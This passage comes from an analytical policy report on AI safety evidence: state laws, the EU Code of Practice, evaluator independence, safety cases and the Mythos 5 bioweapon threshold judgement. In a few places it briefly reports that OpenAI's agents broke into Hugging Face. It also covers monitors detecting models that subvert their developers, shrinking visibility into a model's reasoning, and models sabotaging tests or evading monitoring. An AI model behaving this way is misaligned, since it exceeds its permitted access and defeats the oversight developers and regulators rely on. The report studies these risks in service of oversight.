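| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework and reports of safety incidents | The attorney general and a state oversight office |
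| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual independent audit from 2028 | An independent auditor |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an external auditor | Nobody can enforce it in court |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must describe how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and take account of recognised standards. They must follow these frameworks and disclose how far third parties took part in assessing each new model, though they could apparently meet the disclosure duty by stating that no third party took part. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's limit for a large company.

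SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is the closest the law comes to setting a standard of evidence. If the company announced that its model "cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" based on 40 failures, the attorney general could argue that the claim was misleading. The company could avoid this problem by making a weaker claim, but the EU Code would still require it to run better tests.

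Among California's laws of 2026, SB 813 concerns independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns the enrolment of AI auditors with the state. Such rules can exclude auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but they improve the evidence only if the auditors also have a good standard and enough access to apply it.

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act relies on published frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Faster reports help the state respond to harm but provide little evidence of whether a model was safe to release.

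Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 will add regular outside scrutiny, but their value as safety evidence will depend on what the auditor checks. An auditor can use the company's records to check whether it ran the 40 tasks it promised, but judging whether those tasks support the company's claim requires people who understand hacking and can examine the tests. An annual audit may also come months after a release, so it can't replace testing beforehand.

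On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, so the accord may bring it outside scrutiny that the Code does not. But because the accord is voluntary, an auditor may have only as much access as the company allows, and no court can order the company to provide more.

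A developer that meets the EU standard will already have most of the material it needs for the American reports. Preparing the American reports is less likely to give a developer what it needs for the EU standard, because a company can fully follow its framework even if that framework is weak.

### Can evaluators be independent of the companies that pay them?

The obvious objection to paid evaluators is that the company can choose someone else next time. Even an honest evaluator may give the company the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result, or accept a narrow test because it could lose the contract by demanding more access.

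A company could also commission several evaluations and publish only the most favourable one. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of four evaluators, working independently, has a 30% chance of missing the problem. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and readers who saw only that evaluator's result would be badly misled. The Code makes this harder by requiring companies to provide all relevant results and any available reports from the evaluators involved, but this works only if the AI Office knows which evaluators the company approached.

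Defenders of the current arrangement can point out that developers have the money, the models and the most direct need for testing. Public funding is uncertain, and a group that refuses all payment may be unable to hire good engineers. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, under rules that limit conflicts of interest. An experienced evaluator has a reputation to protect, since a clean report is of little use to a developer if nobody believes it.

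Reputation is a weak check on evaluators, however, when readers can't see their mistakes. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model would not help someone build a weapon, people may not find out for years, or ever. Few companies pay for tests, so losing one large client could also matter more to an evaluator than a vague loss of public trust.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for the same problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people re-measure some of the pollution. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once,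 so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone.

Regulators could adapt this arrangement to AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the AI Office or another public body would assign a qualified evaluator for each risk. Random assignment would work badly at first, because some risks may have only two or three qualified groups. Repeating an AI evaluation would also cost more than testing the air at a factory. But the fund could pay a second team to repeat a small random sample of tests, and evaluators who knew their work might be checked would have good reason to be careful.

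| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee, agreed before testing | The evaluator earns no more for a favourable result | It may still want the next contract |
| A central fund with assigned evaluators | The developer can't choose a lenient evaluator | Someone has to run the fund fairly |
| Published income shares, rotation and cooling-off periods | Readers can see dependence, and long relationships end | Few people may have the right expertise |
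| A right to publish findings and refusals of access | The developer can't easily hide criticism | Some evidence is too dangerous to publish |
| Government testing | The evaluator doesn't need the developer's money | Political pressure, limited staff and delayed access |

The fixed fee and the publication rights need no new institution, so developers could adopt both in their next contracts. The central fund would take longer, but it deals most directly with the developer's power to choose its evaluator. Until that fund exists, an outside evaluation should carry more weight when the evaluator discloses what share of its income came from the developer and what it asked to see but could not.

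## When does the evidence justify saying that a risk is acceptable?

An outside evaluator can confirm that the company's model failed all 40 hacking tasks and that the tasks were fair, but the company still has to decide whether to release the model. Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or internally using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also act in advance if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

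### From test results to a decision

The company starts from its risk tiers. For cyber offence, it might write these:

| Tier | What the model can do without an expert's help | What the company must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write parts of an attack | Monitoring of use |
| 2 | Break into at least half of a set of small, weakly defended networks | Filters for attack code, and vetting of anyone who gets the unfiltered version |
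| 3 | Do the same to well-defended networks | No general release |

Measure 4.1 requires the company to explain why using these tiers keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The company must also forecast when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. If it expects to reach tier 3 within four months, it should have a plan for that tier.

Tiers must be measurable, which can tempt developers to choose whatever is easiest to measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits on other evaluations and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between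 companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such a limit would be easier to apply than tier 2 in the table, but perplexity alone does not show whether a model can break into a network.

Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under Measure 3.4, it may give these estimates in words alone. Words may be the honest choice when nobody has good data, but one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 20%, and an official can't calculate the overall risk from four entries of "unlikely". With numbers, the official could. If each of the four named risks had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%.

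A wide numerical range would be more informative, because the AI Office could see from it how uncertain the company is. If the company put the chance of a major attack at 1–10% a year and the damage at €1–5 billion, the expected loss would be between €10 million and €500 million a year, a 50-fold difference.

The safety margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment itself and failures of the safeguards. Suppose a model breaks into 28 of 100 networks in a company's tier 2 test, where the limit is 50. With past models, better elicitation later added 8 percentage points on average, and the company expects new tools to add another 10 over the next six months. Its best estimate of the success rate users could achieve with the model is then 46%. The sampling error is about 9 points either way, so the true rate could be 55%, and the company should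 treat tier 2 as reached.

The Code does not prescribe this calculation or any size of margin, but it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the factors a margin should reflect. A company that underestimated its last three models therefore needs a larger margin than one that assessed its models accurately.

The company must give details of the margin in its Model Report. The conditions it lists there for abandoning its justification should be observable, such as "a new tool raises the score by more than 10 points" or "a working jailbreak stays open for more than two days". The AI Office cannot check a promise merely to think again when circumstances change materially.

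### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides them into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope matters because a safety argument for a model run on the company's own servers may not hold at all for a downloadable copy.

For the coding model, the top claim might be that offering it through its developer's servers for the next six months does not create an unacceptable risk of a major attack on a hospital network. The company could support this claim with three sub-claims.

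| Sub-claim | Evidence (invented) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out the attack | No success in 40 sound tasks, with skilled elicitation | Attackers may build better software around the model |
| Attackers can't get past the safeguards | No jailbreak in 1,000 hours, by a team that usually found planted flaws within 20 | Someone may find a new kind of jailbreak |
| Staff would notice an attack and stop it | Staff caught 18 of 20 simulated attacks within a day | Real attackers may hide among ordinary customers |

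The model can cause the harm only if all three sub-claims are false. If each has a 10% chance of being false and the three are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

The doubt most likely to defeat this case is that the sub-claims may not be independent. A single skilled group could build better software, find a jailbreak and spread its work over hundreds of accounts. The sub-claims could then all fail together, and the chance of failure could be close to 10% instead of 0.1%. The company could test this by hiring one team to attempt the whole sequence, instead of a separate team for each step.

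In other arguments, the top claim depends on every sub-claim being true. With 90% confidence in each of three independent sub-claims, confidence that all three are true is only 73%. A developer should therefore state whether any one sub-claim is enough to support the top claim or all of them are needed.

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four general forms of argument that a model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, it can be trusted not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The same year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues developed the first form into a template for cyber offence. Their template goes from a threat scenario to simpler tasks that stand in for the attack, and then to the tests.

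Arguments from trust are much harder to support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI research assistant that is trained to be honest by debating another AI in front of a judge. For the argument to hold, the assistant must be good at the debating game, and skill at the game must imply that it is mostly honest. The assistant must also stay honest in use, and its work must be of a kind where occasional errors are acceptable. Developers can test debating skill fairly directly, but the link from skill to honesty depends on theory that researchers have not yet established.

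### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

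The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause all affected training.

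The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the September proposals would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be far better than existing practice.

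Two days before the November post, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
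3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can subvert its developers without leaving traces in its reasoning, Apollo might find no attempts even if there were some. Since Astra's written reasoning already reveals less than its predecessor's, the fourth claim probably deserves the most work.

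### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A company writes a safety case because it wants to proceed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this motivated reasoning and warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A developer trying to show that its model can't hack might unintentionally choose tasks that are less likely to reveal that ability.

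In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, concluded in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

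Supporters reply that a good safety case includes that search. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers first build the positive argument and then look for doubts that could defeat it. One doubt it lists is that evaluators under pressure may bias tasks. OpenAI's dissent report serves the same purpose.

Supporters can also point out that a company without a safety case wants to release its model just as much, and nobody can see its reasoning. This is a convincing reason to write the argument down, but it doesn't show that the argument should be believed. A dissenter whose salary and share options depend on the launch is a limited safeguard. The individual vetoes help more because one unconvinced leader can stop a run, though every leader with a veto works for OpenAI. Having outsiders review the argument as well as the tests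 would reduce the problem further.

### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

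Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, although it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two statements are consistent because helping specialists is different from replacing them. The argument in the system card runs roughly as follows:

1. To replace a world-leading specialist, a model would need original ideas and good judgement about which plans will fail.
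2. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also carried out plans in which it had itself detected flaws.
3. Models tend to do less well in real work than in tests, and they need skilled users to perform at their best.
4. So Mythos 5 can speed up an expert team, but it can't replace most world-class expertise.

The card also contains strong evidence on the other side. In a harmless exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But the exercise is too small to settle the matter.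 If all six pairs had been equally good, that result would have occurred by chance 20% of the time. All six pairs also had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

The reassuring evidence is also limited. Five teams of three people used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Zero successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, by the same exact method that gives an upper bound of 7% for the company's 0 of 40.

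The conclusion therefore depends mostly on expert judgement. Reviewers decided whether an idea was new and whether a gap was critical. Anthropic based its view that models do worse in real work mainly on experience with software, and assumed that biology is similar. It could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It lists this among the limitations that count against CB-2, but the lack of testing is only a reason for uncertainty. There was no formula for weighing the evidence for and against. Under Anthropic's process, its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

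Anthropic described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the border of the threshold. In September it again concluded, with some uncertainty, that the successor, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed with that conclusion. But it criticised Anthropic for relying on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

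The conclusion about the threshold is plausible, but it does not establish that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a state's weapons team has a 10% chance of success without the model and 20% with it. The model would have doubled the risk without replacing anyone. Anthropic seems to have recognised this. Although it thought the model was below the threshold, it rightly kept a safety margin by restricting advanced biology in Fable 5 and planning vetted access to those abilities in Mythos 5.

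Anthropic then judged the overall risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model. That judgement depends partly on intelligence about attackers. Anthropic thought that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's unprotected abilities, for instance by stealing the model, but did not assess that such states were making this a priority. Anthropic has no control over those priorities, and a change in its assessment of them is the kind of condition that Measure 7.2 requires signatories to list.

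### What other industries demand

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations. The regulations call for features such as a valid comparison group, steps to reduce bias and a reliable way to measure the response. The Food and Drug Administration traditionally expected two such trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two independent trials. Since 1997, the law has allowed a single trial with confirmatory evidence.

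The bigger difference from AI is that a drug company can't sell a new drug until the regulator accepts its evidence, whereas a signatory to the Code decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office its reasons. Drug trials are a better model for uplift studies than for safety claims as a whole, because they mostly show that a drug benefits patients like those in the trial. Rare side effects often appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug.

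Under aviation regulators' guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause such a failure. Manufacturers can't observe a rate this low directly, so they calculate it. For example, if two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

This works much less well for software, because two copies of a program will fail on the same input. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates. By the rule of three, a company would need 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

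Littlewood and Strigini also explained that someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. They found that other kinds of evidence, including the quality of the development process, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, could raise confidence somewhat, but not enough to support a figure like one in a billion.

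Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI developer can run a million copies of a model at once and reach 3 billion hours of operation in 125 days. Those hours would count as evidence only if they resembled real use, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Public use supplies realistic hours, but only after the developer has decided to release the model. A developer also could not allow some of the outcomes that matter most, such as a pandemic, to happen even once in a test.

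AI developers therefore can't use aviation's number, but they can adopt some of its practices. Aviation authorities deal with software mainly by requiring stricter development and checking where a failure would be worse. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports a similar view from David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has since left the company. He thinks AI companies should operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. These practices are evidence for a safety case, but a developer can't convert them into a failure rate.

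### When the evidence is weak

A recital of the Code recognises the precautionary principle, "particularly" for risks that signatories can't yet assess completely because data are missing or poor. The only consequence it states is that signatories should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. It doesn't say what a signatory should do when its tests are inconclusive, so the AI Office would have to rely on the safety margin in those cases.

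Developers have gone further in practice by assuming that a model has reached a tier when they can't rule it out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological ability and switched on the safeguards for that tier, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic now applies a similar default for CB-1 and would need compelling evidence to classify a strong new model lower.

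OpenAI did the same for cyber offence on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have reached its highest tier, "Critical". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended close monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

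A simple calculation shows why such a default can make sense. Suppose the safeguards cost C and would prevent an expected harm of L if the model is in the higher tier. If p is the probability that it is, the safeguards are worth having when p × L is greater than C, so the break-even probability is C/L. For safeguards that cost €20 million and would prevent an expected €1 billion of harm, that is 2%. The company would have to be 98% sure that its model was below the tier before it could reasonably leave them out, and few of the tests in system cards could support that much confidence.

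Assuming the worst by default works best when safeguards exist and are fairly cheap. At the highest tier, a developer may not have good enough safeguards, so assuming the worst means stopping. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its safeguards. A pause like this costs much more than adding a filter, and a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to conclude that the evidence rules out the highest tier.

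Precaution can also come too late. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's policy, the models seemed to have already reached the Critical tier. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this and said it was conducting a review. A company that applies the higher tier only after an incident is reacting to evidence of danger, which any policy would require it to do.

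Once a developer has assumed that a model is in a tier, it has less reason to measure the relevant ability carefully. Anthropic says that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when the safeguards for it are already in place, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment. That is a sensible use of time for the current model, but careful measurements would also have helped to show how fast models were approaching the next tier.

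### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether to regulate. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks, which researchers did not yet have. Rules based on a mistaken understanding of the risks can burden harmless products and miss harmful ones. For example, a law restricting which biology questions chatbots could answer would achieve little if the same information was easy to find in a library.

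Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They warned that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially new ones and those that are hard to measure. Industries have also used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1969, an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", years after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. With AI, the companies that would be regulated hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for more evidence before acting could be delayed for a very long time.

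The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their rules may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave them no time to respond.

The two sides disagree less about the next step than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm, while Casper and colleagues wanted the first rules to help governments identify and study risks. Both positions support requiring developers to test their models and disclose the results. A plausible danger is enough to justify such rules, because if a government turns out to have been too worried, it has lost little and learned something. A regulator should need much stronger evidence about a particular model before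 forcing a company to withdraw it, but not proof that the model has already caused a disaster.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision also depends on who has the burden of proof. A company can release a model after 40 inconclusive hacking tasks if the AI Office has to prove that the model is dangerous, but not if the company has to prove that the risk is acceptable. Putting the burden on the company gives it a reason to collect more evidence, as a non-inferiority test does. Measure 4.2 puts the burden on the company, but it also lets the company judge whether its evidence is sufficient.

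## What does rigour cost, and should smaller firms meet a lower standard?

Every signatory, whatever its size, must show that a risk is acceptable. Doing so takes skilled people, computing power and time, which large developers can provide much more easily. The Code makes allowances for smaller firms, but mostly in how they report and organise their work, not in how well they must test.

### What Appendix 3.4 asks for

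Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the people who test a signatory's models and what they need for the job. It requires teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. A team testing for cyber offence therefore needs people who can run model evaluations and people who understand hacking.

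The appendix gives three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Any one of these is enough, so a self-taught hacker with three years in a security company would qualify.

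The team is entitled to the same access to the model, information, computing power and engineering support as outside evaluators. Deep access makes theft easier, so the signatory has to add suitable security. The computing budget must cover long attempts, parallel runs and repeats.

The appendix calls 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design or adapt the test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. A developer with a separate team for each of the four named risks could test for all of them in those 20 days. A small company with only one team would need 80 business days, so the same requirement could delay it four times as long, and its team would have to understand both viruses and computer networks.

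### What the work costs

The clearest public figures are for computing:

| Item | Cost | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the Zero Energy cyber range | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra | AISI |
| One full run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | About $19,000 to $26,000 | ARC Prize |
| Using AI to score the documentation of 50 models | Less than $3 in total | Mamirov and colleagues |
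| Close monitoring of Astra's use of tools | An estimated 20% on top of the computing cost | OpenAI |

Studies that need people usually cost more. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, who could each attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. That is up to 23,868 hours of laboratory time, not counting the time of the staff who designed the tasks and assessed the samples.

A rough budget shows how these costs might add up for the company with 40 hacking tasks. The hourly and daily rates below are invented, but the amounts of work come from the Code and earlier examples.

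| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | Three people for each of four risks, 20 days at $1,000 a day | $240,000 |
| Red-teaming | 1,000 hours at $150 an hour | $150,000 |
| Hacking tests | 40 tasks, ten runs each, at $429 a run | $172,000 |
| Uplift study | 23,868 hours at $40 an hour | $955,000 |
| Total | | About $1.5 million |

Most of the cost depends on what the company wants to claim, because the uplift study accounts for more than 60% of the total. The Code lists uplift studies only as an example of a suitable method, so a company could skip the study if it had another good way to support its claim. But detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% would take 870 participants, and the study alone would then cost about $5.4 million.

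The budget leaves out lawyers, security, outside evaluators and the cost of building new tests, such as AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy. It therefore covers only part of the cost of complying with the Code.

### What smaller firms are excused

The chapter makes concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps (SMCs). Its glossary doesn't define these terms, but European Commission recommendations do. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Under a 2025 recommendation, an SMC exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million.

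| Subject | Larger signatories | SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Full detail | Less detail, as far as limits on size and capacity make this necessary |
| Oversight of risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory board may take main responsibility |
| Monitoring of risk management | A senior executive who does not also run research or products | At least one senior executive; the text does not repeat the ban on running research or products |
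| Assurance | A responsible person or committee, supported by internal audit or an equivalent | Periodic assessment by the supervisory board |
| Outside evaluators | The signatory makes its own arrangements | The AI Office may provide support or resources |

The Code presumes that the arrangements for oversight, monitoring and assurance are sufficient, so a company may organise itself differently if it can justify doing so.

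None of these concessions waives Appendix 3. A company with 40 employees must still meet the full standard for rigour, elicitation and safeguard testing. It must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for the AI Office, because Measure 10.1 has no exception for small companies.

Letting smaller companies report less detail could still weaken the evidence if they choose carelessly what to leave out. A small company can reasonably write three pages about its management structure instead of 30. But leaving out the number of tasks, the model version or the confidence interval would save only a few minutes and make the result impossible to check. The AI Office could prevent this by listing the details that every report must contain.

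The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* went further. It said that performance indicators for systemic-risk models should reflect differences in providers' size and capacity, where appropriate, and it exempted smaller firms from its target for evaluations that others could easily set up and run. The drafters later dropped both ideas along with the numerical indicators.

The promise of support is weak. A small company "may contact" the AI Office, which "may provide" help. The office has about 125 staff and has already sent more than 30 information requests, so it may have little capacity to help.

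### Comparing a new model with an older one

Appendix 2 lets companies of any size skip some of the work, including outside testing, if a new model is at least about as safe as an older one for a given risk. The company checks that, compared with the older "reference model", the new one creates no materially different way to cause harm, does not score materially higher on lightweight benchmarks and has no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model was not on the market before July 2025, it must have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The company must justify the comparison in the new model's report.

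The company can also skip the public summary of its Model Report and, if the model passes for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates. It must still carry out its own rigorous evaluations. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

A newcomer may get little benefit from this. The Code treats a company as knowing enough about its own models, so an established developer can easily compare a cheap new version with last year's flagship. A start-up has no earlier model of its own. It is treated as knowing enough about another company's model only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. This rules out easy comparisons with Claude or ChatGPT, whose parameters are not public.

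Having an older model to compare against solves only part of the problem. DeepSeek's R1 was available before July 2025 and anyone can download it, but the Future of Life Institute found no published account of how DeepSeek had elicited R1's abilities. If nobody has properly tested the older model for hacking, a matching score shows that the new model is about as dangerous, but not how dangerous either one is.

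Lightweight benchmarks are also imprecise. Suppose both models score 60% on the same 500 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores is about ±6 points, or ±5 if the company compares the results question by question and this cuts the variance by a third. The new model could therefore be several points better without the test detecting it. To show with 80% power that it was less than 2 points better, the company would need about 6,300 questions even with that reduction. This is feasible for multiple-choice questions, but not for hacking tasks that take hours to run.

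An easy test can also hide a real improvement, as happened when OpenAI's o3 only tied with o1 on the easier version of a virology test.

Published copies of the appendix differ on what these benchmarks must cover. The Future of Life Institute's copy requires benchmarks of both general and risk-specific abilities. In another copy, the benchmarks need only be "relevant", but signatories must also consider known differences in the models' architecture. Until the AI Office clarifies the point, a careful company would meet both sets of requirements, since a model can improve at hacking without improving much at anything else.

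Benchmarks of ability do not measure a model's tendencies. Step 5 covers tendencies, but only "known" differences count, so a company that never looked for a tendency to evade monitoring would have nothing to report. The route works well for a compressed version of a thoroughly tested model, offered to the same customers in the same way. It gives much weaker support for releasing a newly trained model, however similar the two models' scores are.

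### What industry objected to

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that several requirements would use up limited risk-management resources without clearly improving safety. It objected to listing credentials such as a PhD for evaluation teams, because no accepted standard links them to good evaluations. It added that in large organisations researchers may design a test and security engineers may run it, and that both kinds of experience matter.

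That objection is fair, and the final text largely addresses it by accepting equivalent experience. But it doesn't justify using a team with no relevant expertise. If nobody on the team understands virology, for example, the team can't tell a harmless wrong answer from a useful one, and the company may report a meaningless low score.

The paper also argued that outside assessment should be optional, because the AI Act lets providers choose internal or external testing, few outsiders are qualified, and there are no agreed criteria for judging their tests. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment before release, rather than require it, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked enough expertise of its own, and the provider could find a qualified assessor.

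Under the condition about expertise, large developers with big safety teams could usually have said that they had enough, so the encouragement would have applied mainly to small companies, which can least afford outside help. The condition also did not address one of the main reasons for outside testing, which is that an expert employed by the developer still has an interest in the result. The final text kept outside assessment compulsory, with exceptions for similarly safe models and for cases where the company can't find an evaluator.

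Other complaints were about prescriptive internal assessments. The third draft would have required companies to submit forecasts of a model's abilities, along with plans for handling its risks, four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model. The industry paper argued that training would often still be under way, so the assessment would be premature and misleading. The final text drops this assessment, which seems right because the Model Report covers the same subjects once the company has something to test. The paper also called for removing harmful manipulation from the list of named risks, but the drafters kept it.

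The drafters also dropped a rule that would have required companies to give the AI Office the same report they used internally. They were concerned that companies' lawyers might respond by restricting research on risks. If every internal document would go straight to the regulator, lawyers might tell an engineer who suspects that a model can sabotage its tests not to investigate, or at least not to write anything down.

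The concern is plausible, but there was a good reason to require a single report. Without that rule, a company can give its executives a frank account of the risks and the AI Office a more flattering one. A single report would also have been cheaper to write, which matters most to a small firm.

The final text fills part of the gap. The Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed, and Samwald and colleagues require signatories to keep a record of key decisions that they can show the AI Office on request. A better compromise would be for a senior executive to confirm that the Model Report omits no finding that materially influenced the decision. Researchers could then write rough notes without sending each one to the regulator, and the company would have trouble hiding findings that mattered to the decision.

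### Replies from civil society and researchers

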